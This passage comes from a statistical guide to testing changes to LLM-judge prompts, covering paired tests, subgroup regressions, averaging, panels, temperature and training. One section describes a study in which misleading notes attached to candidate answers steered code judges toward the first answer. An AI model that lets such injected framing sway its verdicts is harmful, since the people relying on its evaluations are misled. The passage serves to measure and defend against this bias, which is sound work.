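A difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 21% of the time by chance. The exact form of the test skips the normal approximation and adds up the coin-toss probabilities:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

If $b = c$, the sum exceeds 1, so $p$ is set to 1. For the 92 changes, the exact $p$-value is about 0.25. The exact form is safer when few items change, and any statistics package can calculate it, so there is little reason to use the approximation.

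The test doesn't use the 908 items that didn't change. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one. Accuracy rises by 35 percentage points, and the exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.04. If the same nine changes had occurred among 2,000 items, the *p*-value would still be 0.04, but the gain would be only 0.35 points. The *p*-value therefore has to be reported with the size of the change.

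Using the same items for both prompts makes the comparison much more precise. The support team's gain of 1.2 points has a 95% interval from −0.7 to +3.1, which would be almost twice as wide if the two accuracies were treated as coming from separate sets of items. Unpaired figures can also hide differences on individual items. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models under test rather than judges, two kinds of pushback made one model change its answer at rates less than a percentage point apart. But for every ten questions where only one kind changed the answer, there were about three where only the other did.

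### Why a non-significant result doesn't rule out harm

An overall test can miss real regressions. If a new prompt corrected 40 verdicts and spoiled 40 others, McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of 1, however serious the new errors were. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about fairness tests of clinical AI agents. When cases are independent, McNemar's test is valid with a single run under each condition, but it can miss effects that go in opposite directions and cancel.

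The test can also miss a small overall loss. With 92 changed items, the result is significant only if the split is at least as uneven as about 56 to 36, a net change of two percentage points. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways to reduce bias in judges on 400 items, estimates that the test needs 40 to 50 changed items to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. That is about right if the changes split 70% to 30%, but a more even split requires many more changed items.

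The reruns provide a separate check. Suppose the old prompt's two runs differ in correctness on 60 items and the new prompt's two runs differ on 50. The average is 55, so the 92 changes between prompts give an excess change rate of 3.7 points. The new sentence almost certainly has some effect, but this rate doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad.

Excess churn near zero wouldn't have been reassuring either, because the excess is the square of the change in probability, so small changes barely affect it. If a new prompt lowers the chance of a right verdict from 90% to 80% on every item in a group, accuracy in that group falls by ten points, but the excess is only one point. McNemar's test is better at detecting small changes like these that all go in the same direction, though churn is better when large changes cancel out.

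The second pair of runs is more useful for checking which changes happen again than for adding to the first pair's counts. The team should not pool the changes from both pairs in one test, because two verdicts on the same item aren't independent. 104 recoveries and 80 regressions from 1,000 items would therefore be weaker evidence than the same counts from 2,000 items.

### Look at groups chosen in advance

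Before running the new prompt, the team listed 20 groups of items it cared about. One group contained 60 requests the assistant should decline, such as a customer asking for another customer's address.

| Group | Items | Recoveries | Regressions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to decline | 60 | 2 | 24 | 80% | 43% | 0.00001 |
| All other requests | 940 | 50 | 16 | 80% | 84% | 0.00003 |
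| All requests | 1,000 | 52 | 40 | 80% | 81% | 0.25 |

For the 60 requests, if each change were equally likely to be a recovery or a loss, the chance of two or fewer recoveries among 26 changes would be $(1 + 26 + 325)/2^{26}$. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The new prompt is clearly worse on these requests and clearly better on the rest, and the overall test combined these two strong, opposite effects into a result that looked like noise.

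Next, the team reads the regressions. Most of the 24 are polite refusals that the experts had labelled acceptable. The judge now fails them because the new sentence in the prompt requires a response to address every part of the question, and these refusals don't. In the second pair of runs, 20 of the 24 change in the same way, so those changes are not just unstable verdicts. Reading the regressions explains the loss, which the statistics can't do, and sometimes turns up a mistake in the expert labels.

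The team can now add an exception for justified refusals. It could also keep the old prompt for requests that should be declined and use the new one for everything else, which would give 834 correct verdicts out of 1,000. Using two prompts would work only if the team could recognise these requests before judging them, and it would make scores from the two groups harder to compare.

Either solution needs testing on unseen items, because the team chose it after looking at the current ones. If the loss of about 37 points remains, 30 new requests of this kind will probably reveal it. Checking that the exception hasn't made other verdicts worse takes a larger new sample of ordinary requests.

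### Groups that most judges need

Useful groups depend on the application, but two are worth checking for almost any judge.

For pairwise comparisons, the team should separate items by whether the better answer comes first or second. Zhao and colleagues gave judges irrelevant notes about the two answers, such as that the first was a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft, without changing the answers themselves. They tested 11 kinds of note on three tasks: writing code, repairing code and writing tests. The table gives Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy in judging pairs of answers to code-writing problems, and the last column is the average of the two before it.

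| Note about the first answer | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |

The note about a refined revision lowered average accuracy by less than a point, but accuracy rose by 26 points when the note described the correct answer and fell by 27 when it described the wrong one. The judge had started to choose the first answer almost regardless of its quality.

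Consistency went up at the same time. Two runs on the same pair agreed 58.6% of the time without a note and 86.1% of the time with the note about a confident tone, even though average accuracy with that note was close to chance. A team that chose the prompt with the least disagreement between runs would have picked one of the worst prompts.

Zhao and colleagues designed these notes to mislead, so the figures don't show how much an ordinary edit matters. But an automated pipeline could easily label one answer as a revision, or name the model that wrote it, in the judge's prompt. The results for a GPT judge are less informative because the team tested it only with the correct answer first, to save money. The "refined" note raised that judge's accuracy on code-writing problems from 80.0% to 89.2%, but without the reverse order, we can't tell whether the judge improved or just picked the first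 answer more often.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the equivalent check is to count mistakes separately for items that should pass and items that should fail. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 32 edited records of AI agents at work. Half contained a rule violation, and half had been corrected to follow the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made six mistakes, but Opus missed five violations and wrongly flagged one corrected record, while Gemini missed two violations and wrongly flagged four corrected records. The sample is very small and compares two judges rather than two prompts, but a stricter or more lenient prompt can cause the same kind of shift in a single judge.

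### How many groups, and how small

If a team tests 20 groups at the usual *p*-value threshold of 0.05, it can expect up to one false alarm even if the new prompt has no effect. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025 for 20 groups. The loss on requests to decline would remain significant even with 4,000 groups.

Holm's method, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses for its paired comparisons, gives the same protection against false alarms and detects somewhat more real effects. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold.

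Neither method helps much if the team finds a bad group by searching through the results. The 92 changed items can be grouped in so many ways that some groups will look alarming by chance, and nobody can say how many comparisons the team has in effect made. A group found this way is a reason to collect new items and test again.

Correction also makes real losses harder to detect, because it sets a stricter threshold. For a release decision, a false alarm usually means reading a few regressions, while a missed loss can affect every later verdict. A sensible compromise is to investigate any group with a loss at 0.05, but to apply the correction before claiming to have demonstrated a loss. The team could also use a one-sided test, since it is looking for harm. *ARGORA* (2026), a method for improving models' reasoning, uses the one-sided exact test to check whether it fixes more errors than it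 introduces. A team looking for losses would test whether the new prompt introduces more errors than it fixes.

Some groups are too small for any loss to be significant. If five items change and all five are regressions, the two-sided *p*-value is 0.06. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI judges of speech recordings with human ones in 48 groups of at most eight recordings. A method that ignored the pairing found differences in seven groups, but only two of these were significant under the exact test. In both, one judge had flagged all eight recordings and the other none. The paper treats the other five differences as underpowered, which is reasonable because the test had little chance of confirming them.

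The next table shows how quickly the requirements grow. The third column gives the smallest number of regressions that can be significant if there are no recoveries. The remaining columns give the approximate group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a prompt that changes 10%, 20% or 40% of the group's verdicts from right to wrong.

| Groups tested | Threshold for *p* | Fewest regressions | Items if 10% regress | Items if 20% regress | Items if 40% regress |
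|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 10 | 125 | 60 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 12 | 145 | 70 | 35 |

These sizes are optimistic because they assume that no verdicts recover, but rerun noise alone usually produces some recoveries. With 60 items in a group and 20 groups, the support team could reliably detect only losses of about 20 points or more.

If none of the ten items in a small group regresses, the group's true regression rate could still be as high as 26%. When such a group matters, the team has to collect or write more items for it, or have people check the judge's verdicts on cases of that kind.

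### What a team can learn without correct labels

Without labels, a team can still measure churn, disagreement between reruns, unreadable replies, and how often the judge passes an answer or calls a tie. These measurements reveal instability or a change in leniency, but not whether the verdicts have become better or worse. For example, without labels the support team would still know that 92 verdicts had changed. Each verdict is either pass or fail, so one of the two prompts must be wrong on each of those items. At least one prompt therefore makes 46 or more errors, but the team wouldn't know which one.

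*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* recommends a check of this kind before any comparison with human ratings. The method makes three small changes to the judge prompt: typing errors in five words, three extra line breaks, and synonyms for some verbs and adjectives. It then estimates how closely each rating corresponds to the texts' underlying quality. A judge passes if this correspondence varies by less than 10% between versions of the prompt, and if at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

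The two thresholds are conventions from other fields. Both measures are averages, so a judge could pass even if a few verdicts changed completely. The paper treats a prompt with reordered criteria or a new framing as a new measuring instrument that needs its own check, even if the old prompt was stable.

Teams can also create items whose correct verdict they already know. Dev and colleagues' Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND, does this automatically. It rewrites acceptable texts to break the rules, which should change the verdict. It also paraphrases texts or changes their length or spacing, which should leave the verdict the same. The tool varies the texts but not the judge prompt, so a team comparing two prompts would have to run the same generated items under both.

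Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four judges and four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on every benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick, by far the cheapest, had the highest average score on two of the three benchmarks that didn't involve agents and came a close second on the third. But most tests used only about ten items. A judge that gets eight out of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the results are better evidence that the tool works than that one judge is better than another.

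The results also show why such tests need a baseline. On a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6, the four judges gave the expected score, on average, to 35%, 40% and 53% of essays with altered spacing. With exact copies of the essays, the figure was only 38%, so most of the apparent failures had nothing to do with the spacing. The judges disagreed with the expected scores anyway, or were inconsistent in how they scored the same essay.

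Generated items need checking too. For the agent records, human reviewers edited 14 of the 16 versions that were supposed to contain a violation.

### Where to spend a small number of labels

If the team can get some expert labels, it should start with the items whose verdict changed, because only those can be recoveries or regressions. Labelling the 92 changed items would show the exact net change for this pair of runs (12 items out of 1,000) without labelling the other 908.

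The 92 changed items are not typical, so accuracy on them should not be reported as overall accuracy. The old prompt is right on 40 of them (43%) and the new one on 52 (57%), a gain of 13 points. Across all 1,000 items, the net gain is 12 items, or 1.2 points.

If there isn't enough money to label all the changed items, the team can label some kinds more often than others, as long as it chooses at random within each kind and corrects for the difference. Let $d_i$ be +1 for a recovery, −1 for a regression and 0 if both verdicts are wrong, which can happen when there are more than two possible verdicts. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the team chose changed item $i$ for labelling. The estimated net change over all $N$ items is

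$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}} \frac{d_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose the team labels all 26 changed items among the requests to decline and a random half of the other 66. It finds 2 recoveries and 24 regressions in the first group, and 25 recoveries and 8 regressions in the second. Each item in the second group counts double, so the estimate is $(-22 + 2 \times 17)/1000$, a gain of 1.2 points. Adding up the labels without this weighting would give 27 recoveries and 32 regressions, and the new prompt would look worse overall.

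The team can't measure the judge's accuracy by labeling only the items whose verdicts changed, because both prompts may be wrong on many items where they agree. In the example, they share 148 errors. To estimate the number of shared errors, the team also needs labels for a random sample of the items whose verdicts stayed the same. The experts shouldn't know which prompt gave which verdict, or whether the verdict changed, since that could influence their labels.

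### A release rule and what to report

A team should set its release rule before it sees the results. The support team could adopt a new prompt only if it meets all of these conditions on unseen items:

- The 95% interval for the overall change excludes any loss larger than the team can accept, such as one percentage point.
- No group chosen in advance has a loss at the 0.05 level that remains unexplained or unacceptable after someone has read the regressions.
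- Every critical group is large enough to detect the smallest loss that would matter there. If it isn't, people check those verdicts, or the old prompt stays in use for them.
- No regression is of a kind that the team has ruled out completely, such as passing an answer that reveals a customer's address.

The new prompt in the example would meet the first condition, since the lower end of its interval is only −0.7. It would fail the second, even though it is more accurate overall.

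Published evaluations rarely include enough information to apply a rule like this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* examined 227 papers that compared systems using LLM judges. About 70% gave the number of items, but only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, and only 20% said whether they had run the evaluation more than once. A team that changes its judge prompt should report:

- the full text of both prompts, the dated model version, the settings, and whether caching was off;
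- the number of items, where their labels came from, and how many prompts the team tried before choosing this one;
- the number of runs and the rerun disagreement for each prompt;
- recoveries and regressions, overall and for every group tested, including the groups where nothing was significant;
- the number of unreadable replies under each prompt, and how the team counted them.

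## What averaging, temperature settings and training can repair

Testing a new judge prompt can reveal which verdicts it changes from right to wrong, but it doesn't make the judge less sensitive to wording. To reduce that sensitivity, a team can average over several prompts, use several judge models, lower the temperature or train the judge. None of these methods corrects an error that the judge makes under every prompt.

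### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a team scores $N$ items under each of $V$ prompts and runs every combination $R$ times. With the judge model and temperature fixed, the variance of the mean score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\phi}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{NVR}.$$

This is a shorter version of a formula from Messing. Its terms come from the same four sources as those in the equation for a single score: items, prompts, their interaction and rerun noise. The item term shrinks only with more items, and the prompt term only with more prompts. The interaction term shrinks with more of either, and rerun noise shrinks with every extra call.

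If scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging over five prompts lowers the error from prompt choice to $3/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.3 points. Adding items would leave that error at 3 points.

The best use of a budget depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose the standard deviation on a 100-point scale is 40 points for items, 20 for the interaction and 15 for rerun noise. The table gives the typical error of the mean score, in points.

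| Design | Calls | Prompts differ by 3 points | Prompts differ by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt, one run | 500 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 500 items, one prompt, five runs | 2,500 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 2,500 items, one prompt, one run | 2,500 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 500 items, five prompts, one run | 2,500 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The extra 2,000 calls are best used for more prompts when the wording matters a lot, and for more items when it matters little. Reruns are a poor use of them in either case.

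Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out which case applies, but a pilot with few prompts gives only a rough answer. If five prompts have a measured standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could be between about 1.8 and 8.6, so the error left after averaging could be between 0.8 and 3.9.

### What the decomposition found

Messing applied the full formula to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models, using five prompts and eight runs of each. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the benchmark's mean score. Differences between answers within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and the interaction between judge and answer for 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4%, so a given wording affected some judges' scores more than others'.

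These percentages describe the error in a mean, so they aren't comparable with the classroom study's shares, which describe the variation in single ratings. In Messing's data, for example, rerun noise was large for single answers but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the mean.

Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would roughly halve the standard error but require nine times as many judge calls. Running every combination of the five prompts and three judges eight times would reduce the error by only a further 5% and require 120 times as many calls as one prompt and one judge.

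Messing also tested the budgeting advice on MMLU, where the prompts go to the models being tested and there is no judge. Most of the error came from the choice of questions, so Messing's method added questions first. After using all 200, it added prompts. At larger budgets, its error was about half that of a strategy that only added questions. A strategy that ran every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's method.

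Averaging is the wrong remedy when a prompt is faulty, as one of the MMLU prompts was. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Messing excluded it because it didn't specify the same answer format as the others, and the prompt-related terms then accounted for 2.7% of the variance. If he had included it and counted the cut-off answers as wrong, the share would have been 70%. A team that finds such a prompt should also remove it. If one prompt in five lowers accuracy by 30 points, the average is still six points too low.

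### Why more items can make the interval worse

A judge with a single prompt can give a very precise estimate of the wrong number. Messing showed this in simulations that drew on his Chatbot Arena matches, each scored by three judges under five prompts. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. A 95% confidence interval based on one combination contained that average about as often as it should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

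The extra matches narrowed the interval around that one combination's average, which differs from the average over all 15. An interval that allowed for differences between judges and prompts contained the target at least 95% of the time, although it was sometimes wider than necessary. The simulation varied judges and prompts together, so the drop to 78% isn't the effect of wording alone.

Averaging can also improve individual verdicts. When the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, the average over 15 combinations agreed with the human vote on 72.5% of matches, compared with 67.0% for a single judge. When they compared answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Some of the gain may have come from using three judges.

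### What prompts have in common

Averaging over prompts brings each verdict closer to the judge's usual verdict on that item, whether or not the usual verdict is correct. If a judge model has the wrong date for a historical event, rewording the criteria is unlikely to help it catch the same mistake in an answer.

A majority vote can even make such errors more consistent. Suppose a judge gets one item right under 80% of prompts and another right under 20%. With five randomly chosen prompts, the majority is right 94% of the time on the first item but only 6% of the time on the second, compared with 20% with a single prompt.

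Switching from one prompt to an average over several can therefore cause regressions too, so it needs the same item-by-item check as any other prompt change.

### Panels of judges

A panel of different judge models can correct errors that only one of them makes. In the safety study by Weng and colleagues, rewording the policy mostly changed different judges' verdicts on different items, which is when voting helps most. If three judges agree on an item and a new wording independently changes each one's verdict 10% of the time, the majority verdict changes only 2.8% of the time.

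*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) supports panels for a similar reason. It describes a jury of LLM judges with models that predict how reliable each judge will be. Changing the judge prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, averaged across data sets, judges and criteria, but the study found the jury as a whole "highly robust" to the change. The researchers retrained the reliability models on scores from the second prompt, so the result shows that a jury can adapt to a new prompt but leaves open whether an existing jury would keep working without retraining.

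The case against panels is that judges often make the same mistakes. If every pair of $k$ judges has an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the answer key, but the errors also had a pattern. Wrongly choosing the label "contradiction" accounted for 51% of them, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of items.

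*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of answers. Together, the ten provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when they all agreed. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much either, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\bar\rho$. That limit is about 4.9 judges in this study and 2.6 in the nine-judge one.

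The two sides describe different errors. Judges tend to react differently to a particular wording, so a panel can outvote an error that one judge makes because of it. Judges more often share mistakes about hard or misleading items, and voting doesn't remove those. In the classroom study, averaging the models' ratings made their relationship with learning gains worse.

### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero reduces rerun noise, but it can increase the differences between prompts.

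Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge chooses answer A 60% of the time under one prompt and 40% of the time under another. Two runs of the same prompt disagree 48% of the time, and two runs of different prompts disagree 52% of the time, so the excess change rate is four points. At temperature zero, the judge always takes the likelier option, so it chooses A every time under the first prompt and B every time under the second. Reruns of the same prompt always agree, but the excess change rate is 100 points. If the judge had chosen A 60% of the time under one prompt and 70% under the other, lowering the temperature to zero would have removed the difference, because it would choose A under both.

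Feng and colleagues tested which effect is larger in practice. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B-IT each compared 40 pairs of answers under 48 reworded prompts, with the answers in both orders. The researchers made four calls for each combination at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0. They separated the disagreement into parts caused by reruns, prompts and answer order. The prompt part nearly equals the average excess change rate between two prompts when the answer order is random.

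The table gives the change from temperature 1 to temperature zero, in percentage points.

| Source of disagreement | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | −34.8 | −4.5 |
| Prompt | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| Answer order | +12.3 | +0.5 |

For Qwen, the rerun component fell from 35.4% to 0.6%, while the prompt component rose nearly fivefold, from 1.1% to 5.4% (interval 3.3 to 8.5 times). The prompt component also rose in further tests on 320 new items and 24 new prompts, by 2.6 to 4.2 points for Qwen and 0.7 to 1.1 points for Gemma.

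With only four calls per prompt and order, two prompts with identical effects can look different by chance. Without a correction for this, Qwen's prompt component would have been about 5.5% at both temperatures, because the fall in noise offset the rise in the real effect.

Temperature zero still reduced disagreement overall, raising the share of Qwen's single verdicts that agreed across prompts from 57% to 71%. But the remaining differences were mostly systematic, so rerunning the same prompt would hardly reveal them.

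### Whether steadier votes are better votes

Feng and colleagues also combined each group of four calls into one decision, using two prompts with both answer orders. An answer won if it received more votes than any other outcome, and otherwise the judge abstained. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced Qwen's rate of wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points, but raised two-to-two ties from 19.1% to 38.8% of decisions.

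The effect on accuracy therefore depended on how the researchers handled ties. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points if the judge abstained on ties and rose by 8.0 points if a coin toss settled them. Both intervals include zero, but a later analysis of 240 items found a smaller, clearer gain of 2.9 points with the coin toss. Gemma's ties and accuracy barely changed.

Most of Qwen's ties came from a preference for the first answer. In 905 of 929 ties at temperature zero, pooled over five sets of calls, the judge chose the first answer all four times. Lowering the temperature had made the judge follow this preference almost every time, so swapping the order of the answers split the vote evenly. The swap stopped position from deciding the winner but couldn't show which answer was better.

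Voting wasn't always better than a single call, either. Feng and colleagues compared the two on 120 new items, across eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule. Choosing the method for each combination based on earlier calls was 3.4 points more accurate than always voting, but only 0.9 points more accurate than always using a single call. A single call was therefore more accurate than voting on average, though the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data.

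Adding examples to the prompt can also make a judge less dependent on the prompt but more dependent on answer order. In an exploratory test with Qwen on 152 items, replacing paraphrased instructions with ones containing examples reduced the prompt component from 0.34% to 0.01%, but the answer-order component rose from 9.8% to 16.7%.

### Training the judge

Training changes the model itself, so it could in principle make the judge apply the same standard across different prompt wordings. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited.

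In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had a judge break answers about contracts into single points, tag each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and list any missing points. They tested Anthropic's small Haiku model with three prompts, before and after fine-tuning it on examples tagged by people. Before fine-tuning, the third prompt gave the best agreement with the human tags. Afterwards the second was best at 0.821, with the third close behind at 0.812, and the researchers called the differences between prompts "notably marginal".

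The number of times the judge used each tag shows what training did and didn't repair.

| Judge and prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 901 | 24 | 362 | 857 |
| Untrained, prompt 1 | 1,229 | 0 | 177 | 445 |
| Untrained, prompt 2 | 1,666 | 0 | 247 | 74 |
| Untrained, prompt 3 | 1,250 | 3 | 190 | 425 |
| Trained, prompt 1 | 1,019 | 3 | 306 | 718 |
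| Trained, prompt 2 | 988 | 0 | 343 | 714 |
| Trained, prompt 3 | 1,018 | 1 | 326 | 651 |

Before training, the judge listed 74 missing points under one prompt and 445 under another. After training, the totals were between 651 and 718, much closer to one another and to the human total. But under every prompt, the judge still almost never tagged a point as incorrect, which is a serious error in a legal review.

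Enguehard and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few incorrect and missing points, so they added artificial examples. The judge then found more of both, but its overall agreement with the human tags fell from 0.821 to 0.798. A team choosing between the two versions by overall agreement would have rejected the one that flagged more errors.

The study covers only one model and three prompts, and it appears to have trained a separate version of the model for each prompt. If so, the result shows that training can make up for a poor choice of prompt, but it is weaker evidence that a trained judge would handle a wording it wasn't trained on.

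Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, addressed that problem more directly by varying the instructions during training. They had GPT-4o rewrite a judge prompt many times, changing the judge's role, the criteria, the format or the language. They then trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-32B with the rewritten prompts, using about 40,000 examples in all.

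Yu and colleagues tested the trained judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, using a standard English prompt, a short Chinese one and a detailed Chinese one. They report "minimal variance" in the scores. This test is also small, and the detailed Chinese prompt resembled those used in training. They don't report an untrained model's results on the same prompts, so the judge may have been stable before training. Similar average scores could also hide many changed verdicts.

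Three successful prompts would be weak evidence for either method, even if they were a random sample. A stronger test would run the trained and untrained judges on the same few dozen new prompts, repeat each prompt at least once, and count recoveries and regressions.

### Steady verdicts and correct verdicts

All these remedies can make a judge steadier, but a very steady judge can still be biased and inaccurate, as Qwen 3 8B was. The table compares it with two of the other judges that Norman and colleagues tested in a study of about 541,000 verdicts.

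Self-agreement and position bias (in percentage points) come from MT-Bench. The last column is Cohen's kappa on JudgeBench. It measures agreement with the correct answers, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Self-agreement | Position bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 | 0.841 |

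The least consistent of the three is by far the most accurate. This doesn't mean that inconsistency helps, since all three are very consistent and differ in many other ways.

Feng and colleagues found a similar split when they let Gemma reason before giving its verdict. On 32 items, disagreement between reruns rose from 1.3% to 9.3%, but the estimated overall error of its votes fell. The rise in disagreement also appeared on 80 new items, while the fall in error is less certain.

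Correctness is also hard to measure. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the answer that people preferred 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance. That can't explain all of it, because with the one-in-three chance agreement they assume, 84.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which they excluded from the percentage but apparently not from kappa.

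A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of verdict it must give. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least one benchmark of human preferences and one of correct answers. They also advise checking for position bias whenever self-agreement is above 0.95. They used only one comparison prompt, so their results don't show whether a different wording would reduce or worsen Qwen's bias.
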